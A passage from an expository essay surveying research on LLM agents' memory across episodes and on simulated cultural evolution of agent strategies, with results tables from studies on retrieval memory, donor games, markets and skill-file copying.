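where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Like the replicator equation, this describes how shares of a population change as its members meet. But payoffs do not appear as a separate term, and a memory that no agent has at first can become common, which is impossible for a strategy under the replicator equation.

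Every agent uses the same table of probabilities as its strategy throughout the run, so that strategy's share stays at 100%. The shares of agents holding each memory do change, which changes the shares using each word. The group therefore has a population state of conventions within the run, in the same sense as agents that adopt written strategies during one very long episode.

When the run ends, the program discards the agents' memories, so the next run starts from the model's base tendency. The other agents also lose any convention that a committed minority imposed on them. If the committed agents return, they still use their word because the program fixes their choice.

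The same convention may nevertheless come back. Runs that start from empty memories are independent, so by the GPT-4o figures, two successive groups that each reach agreement would settle on the same word about 60% of the time for groups of 10 and 96% of the time for groups of 100. Even when a large group settled on the same word again, the first choices of the new run would show that it had not remembered its convention, since they would again be split about evenly between the two words.

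## Experiments on memory carried from one episode to the next

If an agent's notes survive the reset, it doesn't have to start the next episode from its base tendency. But the notes may not change its behavior, and if they do, they may not help. In recent experiments, the effects of keeping memory range from large gains to clear losses.

### One lesson through two episodes

The agent in the first example cooperates in the opening round nine times out of ten. Suppose that it meets an opponent, B, who defects in every round, and that the surrounding program now stores notes.

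After the match, the agent writes a note, "B defected every time, so defect from the start." Some programs keep every note, while others first have a second model or a person judge each one. The program files the notes it keeps with a description of the match, then clears the context.

In the second episode the agent meets B again. The program compares the new match with the descriptions in the store and copies the closest few notes into the context. With the note in front of it, the model defects in round one. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) writes this step as

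y ∼ f_θ(φ(o, s) ⊕ ψ(M; q))

Here y is the output, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and φ(o, s) is the input that describes the current situation. M is the store, q is the query, ψ(M; q) is what the query retrieves, and ⊕ joins the two inputs. The weights are the same in both episodes, so the different opening comes entirely from the retrieved note.

The last step is to delete notes that have become harmful. If B starts cooperating, the note leads the agent to defect against a cooperative partner. A program can track the average result of the matches in which it retrieved the note, and delete the note once that average falls too low. The agent then goes back to cooperating with B in nine openings out of ten.

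*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking in order whether a note's content still exists, whether the agent can reach it, whether the agent uses it, and whether using it improves the result. A note can fail any of these checks. Many memory benchmarks test only whether agents can recall stored facts, so they leave out the last check.

### Similar tasks, similar outputs

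*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that store past tasks along with their own outputs. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. For each new task, the program retrieves the one to four most similar past tasks as examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old.

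The researchers found that the more similar a task was to the retrieved tasks, the more similar the agent's output was to the retrieved outputs. They call this pattern experience-following. It also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

The correlation alone is weak evidence that the agents follow their records. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so an agent that ignored its memory could show some of the same pattern. A second experiment, on the driving agent, is more convincing. The researchers retrieved the same examples but replaced the stored outputs with the correct paths, and this alone immediately changed performance.

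If agents follow their records, which records they keep matters a great deal. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for keeping records, each starting from the same initial store. The figures are success rates.

| What the agent adds to its store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
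| Outputs that agree with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new. Storing only what a language model approved helped a lot with health records, but left the driving agent below its starting point. The strict policy in the last row stands in for a careful human reviewer and is a best case, since few deployed agents have the correct answer available after every task.

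### Errors that return as examples

An agent that stores its mistakes can later retrieve them as examples. If the health-records agent queries the wrong table and the program stores the attempt, a similar question may later retrieve the faulty code. The agent then repeats the mistake, and the store holds two bad examples. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

The experiment compared each driving agent with a counterpart that saw corrected examples. The performance gap between them widened over time when the agent stored everything, and also when a language model chose what to store. Under the strict storage policy, the gap narrowed, and the agent overtook its counterpart after about 2,000 tasks. When the agent started with a noisy memory, its performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks, even if it added nothing to that memory.

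Whether deletion helps also depends on how well results are judged. Removing records with poor results raised the health-records agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% when the program judged results against the known answers. When a language model judged them instead, the same rule lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because it removed useful examples.

Rewriting notes can make an agent perform worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly condensed their experience into lessons and revised them. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the problems its memory came from. Agents whose memory stayed closer to the raw episodes did better, and rewriting lessons in place was the most damaging single step.

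### Memory kept and memory wiped

A researcher can measure what a memory store adds by running the same agent on the same tasks with its memory kept and with its memory wiped. Comparing first and later attempts is not enough, because a retry can succeed by luck. An agent with a 40% chance on each attempt solves a task within two attempts 64% of the time without learning anything. To account for this, *VRL-Bench* (2026) gives every method the same first attempt, then compares each with an agent that retries with no record of its failure.

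*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with hidden rules that a model is unlikely to know from training. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game for five or ten episodes, in three separate trials. Some agents kept no memory between episodes, and others had the full record of earlier episodes in their context. The learning gain in the table is the average score in the last two or three episodes minus the average in the first two or three.

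| Model | Memory between episodes | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Wiped | 31.9 | +0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Full record | 48.0 | +16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Wiped | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Full record | 48.2 | +11.4 |

The wiped agents did not improve, as the fixed-map argument predicts. An agent that resets cannot get worse with experience either, so the −5.1 must come from chance or from later episodes being harder (half of the games change their characters or layout between episodes). The −5.1 gives a rough idea of the noise in these figures, and the gains with memory are much larger.

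The learning gain can also understate fast learning, because its average over the opening episodes includes some that the agent plays with memory. Kimi K3 averaged the same 48.0 with EvoTest, which rewrites its own instructions after each episode, but its learning gain was only 1.8.

Kimi K3 did at least as well on every measure with the full record as with methods that condense it into lessons. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent can revise an early misreading when it has the raw records, whereas a written rule preserves the mistake. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent saw a single combination fail and told itself to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. Opus 5, however, scored higher on average with two of the condensing methods than with the full record.

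Memories from one kind of task can hurt performance on another. In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of simulated science experiments, starting either with an empty store or with memories of household tasks. All the agents could add new memories during the series. Four of the seven memory systems did worse with the household memories than with an empty store, by as much as 28.1 percentage points. Hippocam, the researchers' own system, gained the most, at 19.2 points. It condenses old experience but keeps the original records for the agent to look up.

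### Gains within an episode and gains across episodes

Memory systems also help within a single long episode by storing information that no longer fits in the context. A benchmark that mixes this benefit with learning from earlier episodes can make it seem that an agent carries experience from one episode to the next when it does not.

*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory within an episode separately from memory carried between episodes. In the within-episode tests, the program clears the memory at the end of each episode, so any gains would not carry over to the next. On tool-use tasks with a context of 16,000 tokens (pieces of text), the best memory method raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 28.5% to 43.0%. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the best method added 8.5 percentage points.

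In the tests across episodes, the agent answers a series of questions that share background material. The researchers sorted this material into easy, medium and hard by how well DeepSeek-V3.2 did without memory. On the hard material, the best memory method raised accuracy from 0.0% to 13.0%. On the easy material, even the best method scored 50.0%, against 52.1% without memory. The sorting exaggerates both the apparent benefit and the apparent harm. The model would have been unlucky on some of the hard material, and its score there would tend to rise on a second try with or without memory. The same effect would lower its score on the easy material.

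The tests of tool use across episodes avoid this problem, and their results vary widely. Plain keyword search over past cases raised the success rate at controlling a simulated vehicle from 36% to 88%, while keeping a growing playbook of advice lowered the success rate on stock-trading tasks from 54% to 14%.

*MemBodied* (Pala, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) added a memory to a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. The memory is a set of matrices that the system updates as the robot acts. On five simulated tasks, mean success was 6.4% without memory and 50.0% with a memory that started empty in each episode. Letting the matrices carry over from one episode to the next hurt performance.

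| Task | Memory reset | Memory carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block back where it started | 40% | 18% |
| Rearrange blocks | 92% | 78% |
| Swap blocks | 56% | 36% |
| Find how two batteries fit | 40% | 24% |
| Find the right order of blocks | 22% | 28% |
| Mean | 50.0% | 36.8% |

In the first task, the robot moves a block to the centre, presses a button and returns the block to its original pad. If the starting pad has changed, a memory of the previous episode's pad would direct the robot to the wrong place. Pala and colleagues think the results are consistent with such interference. But they had trained the model with a reset before every episode, so it had never started one with anything in memory. The drop could come from outdated information or from an input the model had not learned to handle, and the test can't show which. Only the last task improved, with three more successes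 in 50 attempts.

Robots can benefit from earlier episodes when the system is designed to use them. In *VLRLA* (2026), a robot had to put a power adapter into one of two plates without being told which. It received a reward label after each episode, and over 44 runs its success rate climbed steadily from the second episode on.

### A memo read by an unchanged model

Xu and colleagues argue that a model does not learn by adding to a store of this kind, because every session begins with the same weights, θ_t = θ_0, however many notes the agent has saved. They compare the agent to a novice with a growing filing cabinet. Physics novices sort problems by surface features, such as whether there is an inclined plane, while experts sort them by principles such as the conservation of energy. In the view of Xu and colleagues, becoming an expert means reorganising knowledge, which adding files does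 not do.

They accept that the whole system can improve a great deal, and they think external notes are often the better choice because people can inspect and delete them. But they claim that the new ability depends on supplying the note. Neither a larger context window nor a model's skill at working out rules from examples changes this, because the model loses the ability when the examples are removed.

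Population dynamics depend little on where a strategy is stored. An agent that reads "defect against B" at the start of each match has a different strategy from one that does not. Imitation dynamics need strategies that last and that other agents can copy, which is possible without changing an agent's weights. Text may suit copying better, since one agent can copy another's file without training.

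There is also evidence that some lessons work better outside the weights. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) trained a model to imitate a teacher that used memory, and this added one percentage point over a control without the memory's influence. Adding retrieval at the time of use, without changing the weights, added 34 points and brought the model level with the teacher. The proposed explanation is that weights readily absorb an average correction, but a correction that depends on the situation belongs in the context. The one-point result is not general, since Gou and colleagues moved much more of their agents' experience into weights on software tasks.

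The reply is right under the theory's definitions, but the memo argument still matters in practice because retrieval can fail. Suppose the agent retrieves the note about B in 80% of matches against B, and cooperates in only 5% of those openings. In the other 20% of matches, it cooperates at its base rate of 90%. Overall, it cooperates in 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22% of openings. Another agent that copied the note but searched its store differently could have a quite different rate, so the strategy depends on the model, the note and the retrieval method together.

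### The wipe test

A researcher can test whether a change in an agent's behavior is held in its memory store by measuring three times how often the agent opens with cooperation. The first measurement is made with an empty store, the second after the agent has gathered experience, and the third after deleting the store. If the rate goes from 90% to 22% and back to 90%, the change was in the store. If it stays at 22%, something else has changed, such as the weights or the standing instructions. Each measurement needs many episodes, because even with 100 openings, a rate of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points.

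Xu and colleagues propose a related test that scores agents both with their memory and with the relevant note or example withheld. The test would use new combinations of familiar concepts and compare agents that rely on retrieval with agents that also update their weights. They have not run it on a leading model.

In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) carried out the deletion step on small networks trained by reinforcement learning, not on language models. Each network carried a short numerical summary of its earlier experience. Clearing the summary removed its benefit in all four tasks they studied. In one task, the network searched a dark room for a hidden key and a door over repeated attempts. When they replaced one network's summary with one from a different room, the network tended to go to where the key had been in that other room on its next attempt.

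In a card-counting task, a network trained without a summary answered 68% of questions correctly. The network whose summary had been cleared did much worse. An agent that relies on its memory may do badly without it, so the right baseline for the wipe test is the same agent with an empty store, not a different agent built to work without one.

Deleting only the obvious memory file may also leave some of an agent's experience behind. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes temporary guidance for a task and then discards it, but keeps a stored record of what it did under that guidance, which can shape later guidance. A program may also have learned which notes to retrieve, and Xu and colleagues count such a learned rule as a separate lasting change. A full wipe has to remove both the record and the rule.

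Both sides of the dispute expect a frozen model to return to its base tendency after a full memory wipe. To Xu and colleagues, this would show that the model had learned nothing that lasts without its notes. For population dynamics, it would confirm the assumption made in the earlier model of memory loss. Moving the store to a fresh agent would reveal more about copying. If the fresh agent has the same weights, instructions and retrieval method, it should behave as the first one did, because nothing else distinguishes them. If it uses a different model, only a trial can show how it will behave.

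### Learning by one agent

These experiments concern the first two conditions for imitation dynamics: that stored information outlasts the episode, and that it changes how the agent acts. The first is easy to meet, but the second depends on what the agent stores and how well the notes it retrieves fit the new task.

The remaining conditions are not met, because each memory store serves a single agent. The strict policies of Xiong and colleagues favour records that led to good results, which resembles selection by payoff. But this selection is among records in one agent's memory, and one agent's success has no effect on what any other agent does. In a population of 100 such agents, one may learn to defect against B from the first round. Each of the other 99 will still cooperate in nine out of ten first rounds until B has exploited it too.

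## Simulations in which the researchers pass strategies on

A researcher can pass the first agent's lesson to the other 99 agents by building the transfer into a simulation. After a period of play, the program scores the agents and copies strategies from the successful ones to their successors. Because the researcher built in this inheritance, change across generations is weak evidence of what agents would do on their own. Researchers can use these simulations to test which strategies spread once inheritance exists, and whether selection is the cause.

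### The donor game over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, December 2024) set the pattern for this research with a game for 12 agents. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, the program pairs the agents at random, with one donor and one recipient in each pair. The donor gives as much as it likes, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Each agent takes the other role in the next round. If every donor gave everything, average holdings would reach 30,720 units after 12 rounds.

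No two agents meet twice, so a donor cannot reward or punish a past partner. The donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner gave in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

Each agent writes its strategy as a single sentence before play begins, and the program repeats that sentence to it at every donation. After the last round, the six richest agents survive and six newcomers replace the rest. The program shows the newcomers the survivors' sentences and final scores, and asks them to modify this advice to form their own strategies. It also resets everyone's resources and donation records. Agents that receive in the last round have an advantage, so each generation plays the game twice, with the roles reversed the second time. A run lasts ten generations.

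The simulation stores strategies, passes them on and selects among them by payoff. Whether the copies keep the important parts depends on the model, because each new agent rewrites the strategies it reads.

Over five runs per model, only groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became richer on average across the generations. GPT-4o groups declined slightly in all five runs, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash groups improved and then fell sharply. Runs of the same model also differed. The three Claude groups that became cooperative had average donations of 50%, 53% and 54% in their first generation, compared with 44% and 47% for the two that did not.

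Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs some minimum level of initial cooperation. This would fit the theory, in which tit-for-tat also fails below a threshold. But even if the starting level made no difference, the two failures would have the two lowest starting levels by chance one time in ten.

In a variant, donors could also give up some of their own resources to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's. Claude groups did somewhat better with this option. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

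### Selection or rewriting

Average generosity can rise because generous agents are more likely to survive, or because newcomers write more generous strategies than the ones they read. Suppose the agents give 50% on average, the six survivors give 52%, and the six newcomers give 56% after reading the survivors' advice. If the survivors go on giving as before, the new average is 54%. Selection and rewriting each account for two of the four added percentage points. Even if the survivors were no more generous than the agents that did not survive, rewriting could raise the average in every generation.

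In the best run of each model, Vallinder and Hughes found signs of both selection and differences between newcomers and the survivors they learned from. Selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run and two of the GPT-4o run. Claude newcomers were also often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while GPT-4o newcomers were often less generous. Separating the two effects would require testing new strategies against a fixed set of opponents, because an agent's donations also depend on how generous its partners are. Vallinder and Hughes left this test for later work.

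A return to the base tendency cannot explain why Claude's donations rose, because the first generation already showed that tendency. If rewriting was responsible, the model must have tended to add a little to whatever it read. The strategies did pick up material that had nothing to do with success. For example, one Claude strategy from the tenth generation raises donations in the final 14% of rounds, although the agents are never told how many rounds there are.

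In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in a different task. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differ only in their standing instructions, do arithmetic with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They earn 100 units for every answer. One market fines them 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charges them one unit for every token they write. When an agent goes bankrupt, the program picks one of the five most profitable agents and has Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's instructions for a newcomer. In a neutral condition, the program removes two agents at random each round and also picks at random whose instructions to rewrite. The agents have no memory and never learn the payment rules or their own results.

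| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the neutral condition, which had no selection, accuracy still rose by 29 points, about half as much as in the market with fines, but this rise was not statistically significant over ten runs. The market with fines replaced only 0.74 agents a round, so its instructions were rewritten less than those in the neutral condition, and rewriting probably accounts for less than half of its gain.

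The market that charged for tokens gives clearer evidence of selection. It replaced about as many agents as the neutral condition did, yet accuracy fell steeply, while rewriting alone seems, if anything, to raise it. The charge favoured instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", because agents that skip their working write fewer tokens. They also make more mistakes, so accuracy fell even though nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers. This doesn't settle what happened in the donor game, but it shows that selection can outweigh a model's bias in rewriting, and that a rise measured without a neutral control is poor evidence of selection.

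### Newer models in a different game

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested newer models with a repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of the donor game, extending a benchmark that Willis and others published in 2025. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles, then turned them into code. The code played the 1,000-round matches without the models.

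Twelve agents, four with each attitude, then evolve by the Moran process, in which one agent dies and is replaced at a time until all twelve share one attitude. The replacement inherits only an attitude, such as "aggressive", and for each match every agent draws at random one of the 25 programs with its attitude. By chance alone, each attitude would win a third of the runs. The cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the aggressive attitude won between 2% and 27% of runs.

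The evidence that aggressive strategies do poorly is stronger than the evidence that cooperative ones beat neutral ones. In four of the ten combinations that cooperative won, it beat neutral by only one or two percentage points, with a standard error of about two points on each figure. Under the standard prompt, cooperative and neutral programs nearly always cooperate with each other and earn almost the same, so which of them wins is largely a matter of chance. Errors in play helped the aggressive programs. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping and eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, the aggressive attitude won 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

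GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in this study, whereas GPT-4o came last in the donor game. Zúñiga Bolívar takes this as a sign that a model's generation matters as well as its provider. However, GPT-4o did well in the 2025 benchmark, where cooperative strategies were the most common winners under the standard prompt. The game or the form of inheritance may therefore explain much of the difference.

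In the original benchmark and this extension, each model translated its own strategies into code, so a model that codes badly could look less cooperative than it is. A follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), used a single outside model to translate the strategies of four Chinese models. Cooperative strategies led in 6 of 12 combinations, and in 9 with a different translator, so a count of narrow wins can depend on which model writes the code. The share of aggressive wins was more consistently low, ranging from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro under the standard prompt.

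### 512 users who copy each other

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who copy each other's choice of assistant. Each of the 512 users has one of six setups, which combine a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) with an attitude (Collective or Selfish). For each setup in each of three games, the model wrote 512 strategies in words and translated them into code.

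The games last 20 rounds. In the public goods game, the program doubles all contributions and shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. After each round, an assistant learns how many of the others cooperated but not which ones. Its code is fixed but can respond to this history, so the assistant adapts within a game.

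In each generation, every user plays four games in random groups and then looks at one random user, whose setup they copy with the Fermi probability, using a selection strength of 1 and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model and the attitude each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Any user whose setup changes draws a new program from the 512 that belong to the new setup. Willis and colleagues reason that people can tell each other which model and attitude they use and how satisfied they are, but usually can't see the strategy their own assistant follows.

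A copier therefore inherits a setup, not the particular program that did well. Only the setup's average quality can spread, and because its 512 programs never change, strategies cannot improve over the generations. But setups are copied exactly, without rewriting, so the bias that complicates the donor game cannot arise.

The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

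| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Some of this follows from the arithmetic of the games. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 2/4 of a unit in a group of four, but only 2/64 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users are Collective, one in sixteen groups of four is entirely Collective. Such a group can do much better than the others, which makes other users more likely to copy its members. A group of 64 is almost never entirely Collective.

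The attitude in the prompt also does not fully predict behaviour. In the common pool game with groups of four, 41% of users had Gemini with a Selfish prompt, yet welfare was 91%, because these users' programs still preserve much of the stock in small groups. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times stronger, Collective users became rarer in this game, but welfare rose because more users adopted Gemini.

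Zúñiga Bolívar sees a tension between these outcomes and the cooperative ones in the prisoner's dilemma, and leaves open whether population size or the selection rule explains it. The number of players per game is another likely cause. A program in a two-player game can retaliate against an opponent that defects, but in an anonymous group of 64, withholding cooperation also hurts the other cooperators.

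### Replicator equations from payoff tables

Researchers can also calculate where copying would lead without carrying it out. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, did this for games in which each agent submits a program that can read its opponent's code. Each agent, based on the model Kimi K2, had one of three goals: to maximise payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten runs of ten rounds, and between rounds each agent saw its opponent's previous program and rewrote its own.

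The average payoffs form a table A with three rows and three columns. If x lists the shares of the three goals, the replicator equation becomes

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx]

where (Ax)ᵢ is the expected payoff of goal i and xᵀAx is the population average. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive goal, depending on where it started. In the Coin Game, where players on a grid can take coins that belong to the other, plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting point.

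The agents in this study adapted to each other over the ten rounds, but that adaptation only helps determine the payoffs in the table. No agent copied another agent's goal. The result is a forecast for a population that follows the equation.

Such forecasts can be sensitive to small errors in the table. In an invented example, cooperators earn 30 against each other and 25 against deceivers, while deceivers earn 28 against cooperators and 26 against each other. Cooperators then take over if they make up more than a third of the starting population. If the correct payoff for deceivers against cooperators is 29 rather than 28, cooperators need to make up more than half.

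### Accumulation in context and in weights

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, compared two places where members of a generation can keep what they learn. The agents were small networks trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. In one task they had to work out a hidden sequence of digits, and in another they had to find a short route through cities whose positions they could not fully see.

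In the first version, the weights are frozen, and an agent learns by updating its internal state, which serves as context. It gets several trials at the same task. In the first trial, it can watch the best agent of the previous generation. It sees that agent less in each later trial and acts alone in the last. The researchers save the internal state of the agent that did best in the last trial, so that this agent can repeat its performance for the next generation, whose internal states start empty.

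In the second version, a generation is a whole training run. Each new agent starts from random weights and sees the best agent of the previous generation less and less often as training proceeds. In both versions, new agents inherit neither a state nor weights and learn by watching. The versions differ in where the agents store what they learn.

Both versions did better than agents with the same total experience in a single lifetime. When agents learned the digit task in their weights, those with one generation of accumulation did better than an agent trained for as long as five generations. Part of this advantage comes from starting afresh, because agents in long training runs settle too early on what they learned first. Resetting some layers of a network helped even without a predecessor to watch, and combining resets with accumulation worked better than either alone.

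The frozen agents first had to learn how to learn from others by watching an artificial demonstrator that knew the answers. If the demonstrator was too accurate, they relied on it and explored too little. If it was too erratic, they did not learn to make good use of predecessors.

The in-context version shows that a lineage can improve while every agent in it has the same frozen weights. But this improvement depends on the saved state. Without a predecessor to watch, the next generation would have to start from the base tendency. The in-context version also differs considerably from imitation dynamics, because the researchers choose a single best agent for all the newcomers to watch, so strategies do not compete for shares of a population.

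### Do people switch agents this way?

Whether these designs resemble real use depends on what passes from one generation to the next and on who does the copying.

| Study | What passes on | Who copies it | What starts afresh | One generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Survivors' one-sentence strategies | Newcomers, who rewrite them | Resources and donation records | 12 rounds, played twice |
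| Pilgrim and colleagues | A profitable agent's instructions | The model, which rewrites them when told to | The newcomer's balance | No fixed length; replacements after each round |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | An attitude | The simulation | The choice of program, before each match | One death and one birth |
| Willis and colleagues | A model and an attitude | Simulated users | The program, if the setup changes | Four games per user |
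| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | A goal | Nobody; the equation moves the shares | Nothing; payoffs stay fixed | None; time is continuous |
| Cook and colleagues | The best agent's behaviour | Newcomers, who watch it | Internal states or weights | One episode or one training run |

Vallinder and Hughes defend their design with two readings of what happens between generations. Users may replace their agents after seeing that other people's do better, or providers may change the prompts or models of agents that underperform. On either reading, the program stands in for human decisions, so it doesn't matter that the agents would not make the transfer themselves. (Agents that choose for themselves what to copy need a different kind of experiment.)

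People try different models. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users of chat assistants used at least two, and 31% of Claude users said they had switched to it from another model. Less satisfied Claude users tended to use more models, which could mean they were looking for something better. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports frequent turnover among the leading models. Most firms still concentrate on a single model, which suggests that they try others but do not rely on several for long.

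Many users also stay with the same model. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied usage on OpenRouter, which sells access to many models. Most groups of new users soon drifted away from a model, but about 40% of the users in some early groups were still using it in the fifth month. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had found a model that solved their problem and had built their systems around it. The researchers work for OpenRouter and an investment firm, and their data record which models people used but not how well the models performed.

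None of this evidence links a switch to the success of someone else's agent, which the Fermi rule requires. Adoption also seems to start too fast for imitation, which starts slowly. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), another analysis of OpenRouter data, finds that use of a new model rises rapidly at first and stabilises within weeks. This looks more like many people reacting separately to the same announcement.

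The simulated users are also very willing to switch. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a selection strength of 1, a user has a 50% chance of copying a peer who did equally well. Even a user who scored 1 has a 27% chance of copying a peer who scored 0. Still, a setup with a payoff advantage of 0.1 would need about 88 generations to grow from 10% to 90% of users. If people compared assistants once a month, that would take over seven years, and providers would replace the models long before then. Willis and colleagues say their analysis concerns where a population is heading, not how quickly it gets there, and leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching.

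The defence is more plausible for developers. A company that runs many agents can have scores for all of them and copy a successful prompt word for word. But giving every agent the same prompt would end the competition between strategies, so the company would have to keep several versions in use and gradually shift work towards the better ones.

Researchers could test the defence with records that follow the same users or developers over time. The records would need to include each agent's setup and results, and what its owner could see of other people's results. If people select agents as the simulations assume, they should be more likely to switch setups when a peer's advantage is larger, after allowing for prices and new releases. When they switch, they should adopt that peer's setup more often than its popularity would predict, and their agents' behaviour should change accordingly. A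 marketplace for agents could run a stronger test by showing success rates to a random half of its customers, much as Grujić and Lenaerts showed earnings to only some of their players.

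## Experiments in which agents copy and revise written skills

Agents that can read each other's files can decide for themselves what to copy. A skill file is a written procedure, such as a list of checks to make before submitting an answer, that an agent reads when it does a task. One agent can copy another's skill file, revise it and pass on the new version.

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, built populations of agents that copy and revise written skills. Each agent earned rewards only on its own tasks and chose whether, when and whom to copy. Searching alone, studying a peer and doing the task all used tokens from the same budget. For comparison, they also ran populations in which the same models could not see their peers.

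### Ten agents and 25 arms

In the first experiment, ten agents played a bandit game for 100 rounds, with no writing involved. Each round, an agent chose one of 25 options, called arms, each of which gave a noisy reward around an average that the agent had to discover. Before choosing, an agent could look up one peer's previous arm and the reward it gave. An agent that used up its 4,096 tokens before choosing earned nothing that round.

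The researchers first used a simple algorithm with no language model to check whether agents could benefit from consulting peers. The solo version estimates each arm's reward, adds a bonus for arms it has rarely tried, and picks the arm with the highest total. The social version uses the same rule to decide whether to consult a peer, and which one, before it picks an arm. It earned about 26 more points per agent than the solo version over the 100 rounds, mostly because it found good arms sooner.

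Three language models did not gain in this way.

| Model | Change in total reward when peers were visible | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −29.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −41.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −51.9% |

Only GPT-OSS-20B's fall in reward per token was statistically significant. With eight sets of payoffs per model, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain or loss. For Qwen, the standard error of the change in total reward is about 11%.

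In 93% of the cases where GPT-OSS-20B agents used an arm they had learned about from a peer, it was better than the best arm they had found themselves, so bad choices of arm do not explain the result. But the agents quickly settled on a few good arms and stopped trying the others. The anthropologist Alan Rogers described this problem in 1988, when he argued that copying helps the individual who copies, but if everyone copies, nobody finds anything better.

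Qwen's agents also sometimes ran out of tokens before choosing an arm. They chose one in 98% of rounds when alone but in only 81% when they could see peers, because they used so many tokens deciding whether to observe a peer and which one.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. In one version they reserved half the tokens for choosing an arm, which raised Qwen's completion rate by about 20 percentage points. In another they blocked copying in a random 15% of turns and made the agent try a new arm instead, which widened the search. They gave solo populations the same help, and the social populations did not reliably outperform them in either version.

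### Skill files

In the main experiment, populations of five agents could improve the skills they copied. They worked on IFBench, a benchmark whose answers must each meet several requirements that a program can check. All five agents started with the same skill file. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a skill, retest one, observe a peer or leave its skill library unchanged. An agent that observed a peer copied the skill the peer had just used into its own library, along with the skill's score on 100 training questions. After its action in each round, the agent chose any skill in its library and used it on a task. A separate program, OpenEvolve, wrote and scored the revisions.

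For each condition, the researchers ran six populations with GPT-OSS-120B and six with GLM-5.3-Flash. They measured accuracy as the share of 200 new questions whose answers met every requirement.

Copying a file takes fewer tokens than writing and testing one, so a population that copies can look efficient only because it stops searching early. Jha and colleagues therefore counted every token that each population used for learning, including those used to develop skills that others copied. They then compared the accuracy of the social and solo populations at a token total that both had reached. The accuracy differences below are in percentage points, social minus solo.

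| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds spent observing a peer | 35.9% | 8.4% |
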